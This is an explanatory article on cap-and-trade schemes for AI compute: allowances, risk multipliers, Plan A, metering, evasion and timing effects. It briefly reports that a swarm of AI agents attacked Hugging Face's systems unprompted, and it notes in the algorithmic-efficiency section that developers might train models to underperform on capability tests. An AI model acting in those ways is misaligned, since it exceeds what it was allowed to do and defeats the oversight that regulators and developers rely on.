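# Tradable compute and deployment allowances for frontier AI, and how they affect the timing of use

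## What a tradable compute allowance is

A tradable compute allowance is a permit to use one unit of computing power to train or run the most capable AI models, and its holder may sell it to another company. It is part of a cap-and-trade system, like the one the European Union has used for carbon emissions since 2005. A regulator limits the total computing power that may be used, divides that total into allowances, gives them out or auctions them, and lets the holders trade. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have put such a system into force for AI. A handful of proposals describe one, but most of the people who argued that year for slower AI development had other policies in mind.

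### Compute, and why regulators look to it

Compute is the work that AI chips do. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), a single operation being roughly one addition or multiplication, or in chip-hours, one chip working for one hour. For a given chip the two units convert into each other. A chip that sustains a thousand trillion operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10,000 such chips working for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25. (These are round figures, chosen only to show the scale.)

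AI companies spend compute mainly on training and inference. In training, chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The compute needed depends mostly on the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. It continues after the training run ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and the compute it needs grows with the number of copies running. A regulator could cap compute for either use, and an allowance for inference is called a deployment allowance.

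*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for regulating AI through its hardware. The paper, by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, compared compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can easily pass it on, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can keep from a buyer. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. A few companies dominate the design of the chips, their fabrication, and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

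Compute is also easy to count, at least crudely. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and Christoph describes compute as "metered, logged and billed" in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could log every job's chip type and chip-hours, then convert the total into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean and Larsen find it much harder to say what a job was for. An experiment can improve both a model's safety and its abilities, and they admit that a crisp line between the two is difficult to draw.

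Companies keep careful track of their compute anyway, because they spend so much on it. Boston Consulting Group estimates world spending on AI compute at about $360bn in a year, 50% more than the world spent on copper, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and that some narrow models could do serious harm with little compute. A cap that stays fixed for five years would therefore permit steadily more capable models. Whoever sets the cap has to keep lowering it or accept that it will only slow progress.

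### Cap, trade and surrender: an example with two firms

Suppose a regulator sets a cap of 100 units of compute for the year and gives 50 allowances each to two companies, Alder and Birch. Both would use more if they could. An extra unit is worth $9m to Alder and $4m to Birch, after the cost of chips and electricity.

Birch sells Alder one allowance for $6m. The allowance is worth $9m to Alder and $4m to Birch, so Alder gains $3m and Birch gains $2m. At a price of $8m, Alder would gain $1m and Birch $4m, but the joint gain is $5m at any price between the two values. Alder may now use 51 units and Birch 49, so the total is still 100.

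At the end of the year comes surrender. Each company reports its metered use and hands the regulator one allowance for every unit, and the regulator cancels them. Alder hands over 51 and Birch 49. Had Alder used 53 units, it would be two allowances short, and would have to buy two more before the deadline or pay a penalty. (Some designs would ask for the allowances before the computing starts, which matters a good deal for a long training run.)

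Further sales can also benefit both companies. Alder presumably does its most profitable work first, so a second extra unit might be worth $8m to it and a third $7m. Birch gives up its least profitable work first, so selling a second unit might cost it $5m and a third $6m. The second and third sales then add $3m and $1m of value. Trade stops there because no price for a fourth unit would suit both companies. The regulator didn't need to know any of these figures, which is the main argument for trading over fixed quotas. Holding both companies to 50 units would have led to the same total but left $9m of value unused.

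The example depends on the cap being tight. If Alder and Birch each wanted only 40 units, an allowance would be worth nothing and the scheme would restrain nobody. Christoph describes a similar case in Europe, where regulators issued too many carbon permits at first and the price crashed.

A deeper difficulty is that the risk from a unit of compute can depend on who uses it. In carbon markets, regulators can be indifferent to who sells to whom, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever factory emits it. But if Birch has strong safeguards and Alder has weak ones, a sale of compute allowances from Birch to Alder leaves total use unchanged and may still raise the risk. Christoph concedes that compute is not itself harm, and proposes weighting the allowances so that a developer with poor safeguards must hold more of them for each unit it uses. That seems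 sensible, but it complicates the scheme, because total compute would then depend on who held the allowances. If Alder needed one and a half allowances per unit, for example, an allowance bought from Birch would cover only two-thirds of a unit.

### Allowances, rental contracts and futures

A compute allowance would be a legal permission. It can be confused with what companies already trade, which is access to chips or protection against changes in the price of that access. An allowance would provide neither, so a company holding a thousand of them would still need somewhere to run its model.

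Access to compute comes from owning chips or renting capacity. Data-centre owners rent it out for fixed periods, often several years, and smaller customers look for spare capacity through brokers, some of whom work over WhatsApp and Telegram. A long contract fixes the price, which protects the buyer if prices rise but not if they fall sharply, as Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset* points out.

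A compute future is a financial contract on the rental price of chips at a later date. Suppose a company plans to rent 10 million chip-hours next spring and uses futures to lock in $3 an hour. If the price rises to $4, its rental bill is $10m higher than planned and the futures pay it about $10m. If the price falls to $2 it saves $10m on rent and loses as much on the futures. No chips change hands through the futures at all. The contracts that Compute Desk (2026), a price-index company, announced on 3 December work in this way: they settle in cash against its indexes of chip rental prices, on a trading venue that Cyprus's financial regulator supervises. (The company calls them the first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue.)

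Trading is expected to start later in the United States. The exchange operator CME Group had hoped to begin in early October, according to Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission then extended its review by at least 60 days, which moves the earliest start to 2027, according to *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN that cites unnamed sources in the Financial Times. One of the regulator's worries was that a few suppliers control an opaque rental market and might manipulate the price.

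Chip rental futures would be a poor hedge against rising allowance prices, because rents and allowance prices could move in opposite directions. When a regulator lowers a cap, allowances become scarcer and more expensive. Companies covered by the cap can't use as much compute, so they want fewer chips, and rents may fall. A developer that had bought futures to guard against rising rents would then lose money on them just as its allowances became more expensive to replace. How far rents fell would depend on how much of the world's demand for chips the cap covered. If most chips served uses outside the cap, rents might hardly change.

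### The debate of 2026

Christoph's article came out some months before slowing AI down became a mainstream demand. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and he feared this could outrun anyone's ability to control the result. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting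 training. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with him about the need to pace.

President Trump, who treats AI as a contest with China, rejected calls for an AI slowdown within days, while Congress remained divided and inactive (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*; Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). But days before the speech, his administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries. Its controls govern who may have compute abroad and don't limit how much American companies use at home.

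A demand for a slower pace leads fairly naturally to a limit on compute, the quantity people know how to count, but less naturally to a market. The week after the July letter, the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that each company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research. The other ways it lists to enforce a limit include taxes, subsidies and absolute maximums, but not trading. In a post of 18 November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed limiting research that improves AI capabilities to 15% of compute from January 2027, which they roughly estimated would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

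Rules of this kind limit each company's research to a share of its own compute. A company that doubles its stock of chips can double its research, so the industry's total can keep growing. A cap divided into tradable allowances would fix that total while letting companies buy and sell shares of it.

Most recently, on 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed five principles for legislation, the last of which is to pace the frontier. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he named two ways to do this. The law could limit the compute that companies devote to raising capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. He preferred the second. Another summary, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期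 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), describes only the rule based on ability. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with a proposal for adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking a deal with China. So in early December any compute limit was still one option among several, and few of the main participants had taken up the idea of making it tradable.

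### The problem of timing

Any such system would have to deal with how companies react when they expect a cut. Suppose it is October, Birch has 20 allowances left, and it hears that the regulator may cancel every unused allowance at New Year. Birch had meant to use them in January, when its data would be ready. It now has a reason to start at once with worse data, or to sell to Alder, which will use them before the deadline. Either way, the prospect of a cut brings forward some of the computing that the cut was supposed to prevent. AI Futures Project mentions a similar problem, in which companies facing a ban on frontier training might generate training data early and keep it for later. If Birch could instead keep its allowances and expected the cap to tighten, it would do better to wait, because each allowance would become more valuable.

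## What the allowance counts and how use is metered

Whether Birch rushes to do its computing before New Year or saves its allowances depends partly on what an allowance permits. A regulator could count the operations used in training, those used in inference, the chips a company owns, or the copies of a model it runs at once. Each measure misses something, and a company can shift the use counted by some measures to another date more easily than the use counted by others.

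### Four possible units

A regulator can check training FLOP in two ways. It can convert the chip-hours in a company's logs. Or it can estimate the work from the finished model, because training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with 500 billion weights that passes once through 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the logs show 8.6 × 10^25, the company has some explaining to do. Restarts after hardware failures might account for the difference, and so might a second model. (The rule of six assumes that the model uses all its weights on every token, which many large models don't.)

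The count leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers run many small experiments before a large run, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones, which is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts, so much of the compute can go into the attempts. Training is also the easiest use to reschedule, because no customer needs it at a particular hour. A developer with the chips and data can start in October or in January.

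Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, so an auditor can compare a company's chip logs with the number of tokens it processed. The biggest gap in this metering is models whose weights anyone can download, since users run them on their own hardware. A company can't serve customers' requests before they arrive, and most customers want answers at once, but it can shift the inference it does for itself, such as writing training data or running research agents. A yearly allowance doesn't limit peak use. A company with 365 units could use one a day, or about 12 a day for a month and then none. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes an allowance scheme for inference, mainly to reward efficiency.

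Counting chips is simpler, because a chip is either there or not. But a register of chips doesn't show how they are used, and an owner could switch all of them from serving customers' requests to training overnight. AI Futures Project worries that if an international agreement keeps a large stock of chips away from AI research and then collapses, the signatories could use the whole stock for research and progress might be extremely fast. An owner can't save a chip's idle time, since a chip that does nothing on Monday does no extra work on Tuesday, but it can build capacity before a limit takes effect.

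A cap on the number of copies running at once would suit some dangers better than the other units do. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a swarm of agents acting together, and a cap on copies would limit the size of a swarm. No published proposal seems to use this unit, perhaps because a copy is hard to define. One set of weights in a chip's memory can answer dozens of users at the same time, a fast copy does the work of several slow ones, and a small model would count the same as a large one. As with chips, running fewer copies at night doesn't let a company exceed the cap during the day, unless the regulator averages the count over time.

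A FLOP allowance sets a total amount of computing that its holder can use early or late, while an allowance counted in chips or model copies limits the rate of use. If allowances were counted in chips or copies, the rush before a cut would come more in construction and model launches than in computing itself.

### Christoph's risk-weighted allowances

Christoph's allowances would count training compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Other runs would need no allowances. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards, and of how easily people could misuse its models, would inform a multiplier on the number of allowances it must hold. Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules that require more capital against riskier assets.

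He suggests no values for the multiplier, so take 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one. The rule is

allowances needed = multiplier × compute used.

A run of 100 units needs 80 allowances at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at 1.5. If allowances cost $6m each, as in the sale between Birch and Alder, the better rating saves $420m on a single run. That gives developers a strong reason to spend money on safeguards, which is what Christoph wants. But the total computing allowed under a cap would vary a good deal with the ratings. A cap of 1,000 allowances covers 1,250 units if every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, and about 667 if every multiplier is 1.5.

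Now suppose Birch buys 80 allowances and starts its 100-unit run. After 60 units, the evaluators test a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state). They find the model much better at hacking than anyone expected, and the regulator raises the multiplier to 1.5. The first 60 units took 48 allowances, so Birch has 32 left, but the remaining 40 units now need 60. Birch has to buy 28 more, for $168m at the old price, or stop after about 21 more units. It would be worse off if the regulator applied the new multiplier to the whole run. Birch would then owe 90 allowances for the first 60 units, and would be ten short before computing anything more.

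For Birch, the reassessment amounts to a cut, even though the regulator has neither lowered the cap nor cancelled an allowance. Developers would presumably time their computing around reassessments, finishing before the evaluation if they expected a worse rating and waiting until after it if they expected a better one. A regulator could prevent both by fixing the multiplier when a run begins, but it would then have to let Birch finish a model that the evaluators had just found dangerous, or stop the run under some other rule.

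### The chip and robot caps in Plan A

The other prominent scheme for trading compute comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. It describes how the American and Chinese governments might agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course of action "Plan A" and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

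In the scenario, AI-run factories could build chips and robots very quickly, so the governments confine such industry to special economic zones and let production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. They auction tradable allowances to build robots or compute. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Demand for both is so high that an allowance for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, allowances for all 80 million would be worth $16tn.

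Based on one estimate, a limit of fourfold growth a year would hold compute to roughly its present growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate that the cumulative compute used for frontier models doubles every six months, which is fourfold in a year. The limit would restrain the scenario's economy only because AI-run factories could otherwise grow faster. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, give the limit as one doubling a year. They may mean the growth of the economy, since they put that growth at about 85% for 2032–33.

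Plan A's allowances cover building machines rather than using them, which makes the allowances easier to enforce. Growiec and colleagues regard them as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, but harder to evade, because a company has to buy the allowance before it builds the machine. The drawback is that the machine keeps working after its owner has paid for the allowance, so lowering the cap on new chips would achieve little if governments later wanted less computing. They would have to switch off existing chips.

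The robot cap could also be very difficult to negotiate. China has more robots than the United States, and a limit per head of population would reduce its lead. The United States would object to a limit based on the number each country already had. Both would need to agree on what counts as a robot, and it isn't obvious whether a driverless lorry or an automated warehouse crane does. These arguments might hold up the more urgent agreement on AI chips, so it would probably be better to leave robots out at first and add them a year or two later. The opposite worry is that 2032 is too late, because AI may displace many workers before then.

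The price of $200,000 is also doubtful, because companies would probably pay well over that for permission to build a robot if robots are as productive as the scenario assumes. The cap could also become a partisan issue in the United States, with Democrats wanting a low one to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth.

### Limits without trade

A law could set a ceiling on each training run. If the ceiling is 100 units, Alder may train five models of 100 units each but not one of 500. A tradable cap alone would let Alder buy allowances from the whole industry and put them all into a single run. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, trade might do more harm than fixed quotas would. A regulator who allowed trade would probably also want a ceiling on each run.

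AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of compute for outside customers and safety research that would leave 5% for making models more capable. It assumes that the safety research would also raise capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of compute would. The group would start the safety share at around 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked. Setting the customers' share at 100% would amount to a pause.

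The period over which a regulator measures such shares strongly affects when a company can do its research. Five per cent of a year is 18 days, so under a yearly average a company could in theory use all its chips for research for 18 days and serve customers for the rest of the year. Its customers wouldn't accept that, but it could make a smaller shift, such as bringing several months' research forward to January if it expected a stricter share in the spring. A daily minimum would prevent this.

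Other rules set a delay without limiting the amount of compute. The same group suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed, works similarly. Companies can't shorten the wait by buying days from one another, so the end date depends only on when the wait starts.

Engineers could also alter the hardware to restrict data traffic between groups of chips. This would obstruct large training runs, which need thousands of chips to exchange data continually, but permit inference, because a few chips can answer a customer's question. AI Futures Project wants to develop such conversions before any international agreement, and parts of the work are already in progress, according to the suggestions for further work on *Plan A*. Converted chips could still generate training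 data for later use.

### Records, registers and auditors

A regulator's cheapest source of data on compute use is cloud companies' bills. These are fairly trustworthy because the cloud company wants payment for every hour used and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use. There is no such check when a developer runs its own data centre, because it bills nobody and keeps the only logs.

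A register of chips would at least show who should have logs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a blogger who helped write Plan A, describes the register that the plan proposes. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Any data centre that trained models would enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. Eventually, the chips would have a built-in way for either the American or the Chinese government to stop them running.

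The blogger guesses that all this would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, and compares the burden to American controls on addictive medicines. He also points out that the US government introduced related rules in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to check who their customers are and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips go, so parts of a register already exist, though for a different purpose.

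Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The remaining 1.5% is 15,000 chips in every million, more than the 10,000 in the 100-day training run described earlier. But AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that share of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Ordinary phones and computers could stay outside the register for now, because training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, the plan's options would be to extend cap-and-trade to them or redesign their chips to be useless for training.

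Even a complete register wouldn't show what the chips were computing, so AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies, with the same access as trusted employees, to check that compute recorded as customer service was used for that. The auditors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers, and equipment on the network cables could provide a separate measurement. However, a device that reads traffic closely enough to classify it might also read customers' private conversations. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a company prove what it ran without revealing the content. The group thinks that government-backed auditors would be enough within one country, but that rival governments would need stronger checks built into the hardware.

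### Splitting, relabelling and moving abroad

Suppose only runs above 50 units need allowances. Alder wants a run of 90, so it trains for 45 units, saves a checkpoint, and begins a "new" run of 45 from there. Christoph names this kind of splitting as one of the problems for his scheme. The obvious remedy is to add up all the compute in a model's ancestry, but it isn't clear where the ancestry ends. If Alder trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the small model benefits from the large one's training. Counting that training against every descendant would count the same compute repeatedly, but ignoring it would let developers pass abilities on to new models while using few allowances.

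Splitting a run saves allowances only because there is a threshold. If every unit of compute needed an allowance, two runs of 45 units would need as many as one run of 90. Without a threshold, however, every university laboratory would need allowances for its experiments, and the regulator would have to audit far more companies and institutions. A threshold based on each company's total compute use in a year might be a reasonable compromise.

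Relabelling is harder to stop. Suppose Alder needs its model to attempt a million programming tasks so that it can train on the successes. It could sell access to an outside firm that runs the attempts, grades them and sells the results back. Alder's records would list this work as inference sold to a customer. AI Futures Project describes this scheme and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use. A regulator could instead issue one kind of allowance for both training and inference. Alder would then gain nothing by relabelling, but a cut in allowances intended to slow training would also raise the cost of answering customers.

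Alder might also rent chips in a country without a cap. Covering companies rather than buildings would help, because Alder would then need allowances wherever it computes. The regulator would still depend on foreign data centres for records, and Christoph suggests that countries recognise one another's audits. Foreign competitors would remain outside the cap. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. A purely American cap might therefore be tolerable for about a year, and allowance holders would know that the government could loosen it if China came close.

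### Penalties

Christoph would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to make evasion more expensive than compliance. The penalty needed depends on the chance of detection. If Alder hides ten units, it saves $60m by not buying ten allowances. If an audit has a one in five chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed $300m for cheating to lose money on average. At one in twenty, it has to exceed $1.2bn. Better metering therefore allows smaller penalties, which courts are more likely to uphold and companies are more likely to be able to pay.

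Another weakness of fines for AI is that a model Alder trained with compute it had no right to use still exists after Alder has paid. A factory that emits too much carbon this year, by contrast, can emit less next year, leaving the climate roughly where it would have been. Escalating fines may not deter a developer who needs to cheat only once to get far enough ahead that the fine hardly matters. For large training runs, a regulator would probably have to collect the allowances in advance, and would need the power to halt a run or forbid the use of the finished model.

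### Is compute a fair substitute for harm?

A cap on compute could discourage safety, because compute is not itself harm and some safer ways of building AI need more of it. AI Futures Project gives the example of companies choosing algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. Suppose the efficient method takes 100 units of compute and has a risk multiplier of 1.5, while the safe one takes 1,000 units and has a multiplier of 0.8. The efficient run needs 150 allowances and the safe run needs 800. The safe method would need a multiplier of 0.15 for both runs to need the same number of allowances. Modest risk multipliers therefore don't remove the disincentive when the safer method uses far more compute.

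The group also objects that restricting AI research to a constant share of compute would provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time would be more valuable later, when a mistake could be catastrophic and models could help with safety research. The group would prefer a system in which outside experts estimate the risk from each company directly and companies are forbidden to exceed, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company could then move faster whenever it showed that doing so was safe.

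But nobody can meter a 1% risk, so assessors would have to judge it. AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors for favourable judgements, and that a hostile government could use the judgements to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit applies to all companies alike, and an auditor can use records to show that a company broke it. Christoph's multiplier loses part of that advantage because an evaluator's opinion can change what a company owes by hundreds of millions of dollars. The objection is therefore stronger against using compute to decide which developers are dangerous than against using it to limit how fast they all progress.

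### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A cap in FLOP limits the number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to achieve more with each one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of inference per token falls about 40-fold a year, while the price of a chip's computing falls 30%. Cheaper chips alone would make inference about 1.4 times cheaper (1 ÷ 0.7), so other changes must account for a factor of about 28. These changes include better algorithms and smaller models, but they may also include thinner profit margins. The figure also covers only inference, and training may improve at a different rate. The factor of 28 is therefore best treated as a high estimate of how quickly the FLOP needed for a given ability is falling.

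Even much lower rates would quickly undermine a cap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap C allows as much as C × g^t would with today's methods. The table assumes a cap of 100 units and uses illustrative rates.

| Yearly improvement | Worth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Cap in year 5 that would only match today's 100 |
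|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 200 | 800 | 3,200 | 3.1 |
| Threefold | 300 | 2,700 | 24,300 | 0.4 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.001 |

At threefold improvement, a regulator who merely wanted to hold abilities at today's level would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. Under Plan A's growth limit the same rate of improvement would combine with four times as much compute to give a twelvefold increase a year. (The plan deals with this partly through a separate ceiling on what AI may be able to do.)

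A cap may also speed up efficiency gains. A company that can't buy more compute at a reasonable price has more reason to pay researchers to make better use of what it has, and AI Futures Project accepts that people would keep making inference more efficient even during a pause in training. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, which would remove much of the private reward for finding better ones but also pass every discovery to anyone with hidden chips. Steady improvement gives a holder who can save allowances a reason to wait, because each allowance will achieve more next year.

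To keep up, a regulator could tie the cap to measured ability. AI Futures Project recommends something similar for its minimum shares. The government would test companies' internal models and adjust the shares according to an index such as Epoch AI's, which combines many tests into one score. Developers might train their models to do badly on the tests, though the group expects that auditors could usually detect this. Even if no one cheated, the tests would detect an advance only after it happened. A company that had just found a much better algorithm would know that a cut was likely and could use its allowances before the regulator found out.

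## Who receives allowances and how they are traded

If a regulator issues 150 allowances for the year and each sells for $6m, the allowances are worth $900m. The regulator can auction them and keep the money for the public, or give them to companies according to their past use of compute or their output. The choice mostly affects who pays, and may hardly change how much computing each company does once the cap is in force. But it can greatly affect what companies do before the cap takes effect.

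### Auctions, past use and benchmarks

Suppose that last year Alder used 120 units of compute and Birch used 80. Each produced 100 units of output, so Birch is more efficient. A third company, Cedar, used no compute but wants to start next year. The regulator caps total compute at 150 units.

In an auction, all three companies bid, and the price settles at the level where they want 150 allowances in total. Cedar pays the same price as the others. Plan A would auction its allowances, and Christoph would spend some of the revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

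Grandfathering gives companies free allowances in proportion to their past use. The formula is A = γ × H, where A is a company's allowances, H is its recorded use and γ is the same fraction for every company. Here γ is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, so Alder gets 90 allowances and Birch gets 60. Cedar, which has no recorded use, gets none and has to buy allowances from its competitors.

With a benchmark, the regulator gives each company a fixed number of allowances per unit of output. Britain's carbon market bases its benchmarks on the average emissions intensity of the most efficient 10% of installations, according to the UK government's *UK ETS free allocation review analytical annex*. If the regulator uses Birch's rate of 0.8 as the benchmark, Alder and Birch qualify for 80 allowances each. That makes 160, so the regulator has to reduce each company's allocation to 75 to fit the cap. The EU does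 the same with a correction factor, which fell from 94.27% in 2013 to 78.01% by 2020, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

| Method | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Government | Rewards before the baseline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Pays $6m each | Pays $6m each | Pays $6m each | Receives $900m | Nothing |
| Past use | 90 free, worth $540m | 60 free, worth $360m | None free | Nothing | Using more compute |
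| Output and benchmark | 75 free, worth $450m | 75 free, worth $450m | None free | Nothing | Producing more output |

All three methods might lead to the same use of compute. When Alder uses a free allowance, it gives up the $6m it could have made by selling it, so it should run only the computing it would have run if it had paid for the allowance. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. They list several things that can undermine it, including market power, transaction costs, companies that don't minimise their costs, and allocations that depend on what companies do. They found support for the property in some existing schemes but not all. A compute market would probably have a few very large buyers, and allocations might well depend on companies' recent behaviour, so I would not rely on the property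 here.

Governments usually give away many of the allowances because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Britain gives the full free allocation to industries at significant risk of moving, and currently gives others 30%. Free allowances based on past use keep a company at home only if it would lose them by leaving.

### What an allowance is worth

Suppose an extra chip-hour is worth $5 to Birch and rents for $2. Birch would then pay up to $3 for an allowance to use it. The market price of an allowance settles near the value of the least valuable chip-hour used under the cap, minus the rent. If a lower cap left room only for chip-hours worth $8 or more, the price would rise to about $6, or to $6.50 if weaker demand for chips also lowered the rent to $1.50.

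If chips run out before allowances do, companies instead bid the rent for chips up to $5. An allowance then has no value for use that year, though it may have some value if its holder can save it.

Under Christoph's risk multiplier, Birch could pay up to $2 per allowance if its multiplier were 1.5, and up to $3.75 if it were 0.8. A careful developer could therefore outbid a careless one that valued the computing equally.

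### Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to use less energy, and academics and smaller companies to be able to compete. Their scheme caps only the inference that companies do for consumers, because they think a cap on all computing would be unrealistic and would damage research. Inference also brings in most of the revenue and accounts for a large share of AI's emissions. They estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is close to the amount needed to train a leading model.

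Exempting training is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and other uses. A company that had to serve fewer customers might therefore use the freed compute for training. Gan also reports that one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, so the scheme would not restrict most of that laboratory's computing.

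Each company's allocation is

A = O × B × C.

A is the number of allowances, each of which permits a fixed amount of power, such as one megawatt, for the year. O is the company's output, measured in FLOP of inference. B is the benchmark, the power that the regulator allows per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that runs on clean electricity or lower for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly. With its allowances, a company can do F = A ÷ E of computing, where E is the power it actually needs per FLOP.

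Suppose Birch does 100 units of inference a year, each of 10^25 FLOP, and the benchmark is 0.5 megawatts per unit. With C at 1, Birch receives 100 × 0.5 × 1 = 50 allowances. Its chips need only 0.4 megawatts per unit, so its allowances would cover 50 ÷ 0.4 = 125 units. If it stays at 100, it needs 40 allowances and can sell ten. Alder also does 100 units but needs 0.6 megawatts for each. It receives 50 allowances but needs 60, so it buys Birch's ten.

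Birch has earned money from its efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, but the two companies are still doing 200 units of inference between them. To reduce that total, the regulator would have to set a stricter benchmark. At 0.4, the companies would together receive 80 allowances but would need 100 to carry on as before.

The benchmark can fall without total FLOP falling, although Bornstein and Bedi expect both to fall each year as companies become more efficient. If better chips halved B and both companies' E, each company would get half as many allowances, but each allowance would cover twice as much computing. And if both companies doubled their output, the formula would double their allowances. The formula needs something like the EU's correction factor to work as a cap.

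The formula also rewards only one kind of efficiency. If Birch answered the same questions with half the FLOP, its measured output would halve, and its allocation would eventually halve too.

### The result on lower FLOP use

Bornstein and Bedi support the scheme with a small model of one company. The company chooses x, the FLOP it uses in a year, to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax.

The first term represents the model's errors, which shrink as x grows, at a rate that depends on k > 0. In the second term, a is the cost of each FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

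Under cap-and-trade the company can also sell y FLOP of its permitted total F at a price b, or buy if y is negative. It now maximises −x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than F. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller than before whenever b is above zero. With k = 1, the earlier example's $2 rent as a and its $3 allowance as b, use falls by about 37%. F doesn't appear in this formula, so a bigger free allocation makes the company richer without changing how much it computes, which is the independence property again.

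The algebra is right, but it assumes most of what one would want to find out. The company can buy or sell any amount without changing the price, there is only one year, nobody cheats, and customers' payments are left out. Most importantly, it assumes that the price b is positive. If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company would use 10 units without the scheme and about 7.1 with it, so if F is 10, it sells 2.9 and is better off. But if every company is in this position, they all want to sell and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10.

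The result shows that companies use less compute when a scheme makes it more expensive, but whether a scheme does that depends on the total number of allowances. The simulations in which companies with large allocations end up better off have the same problem, because those companies can't all be sellers.

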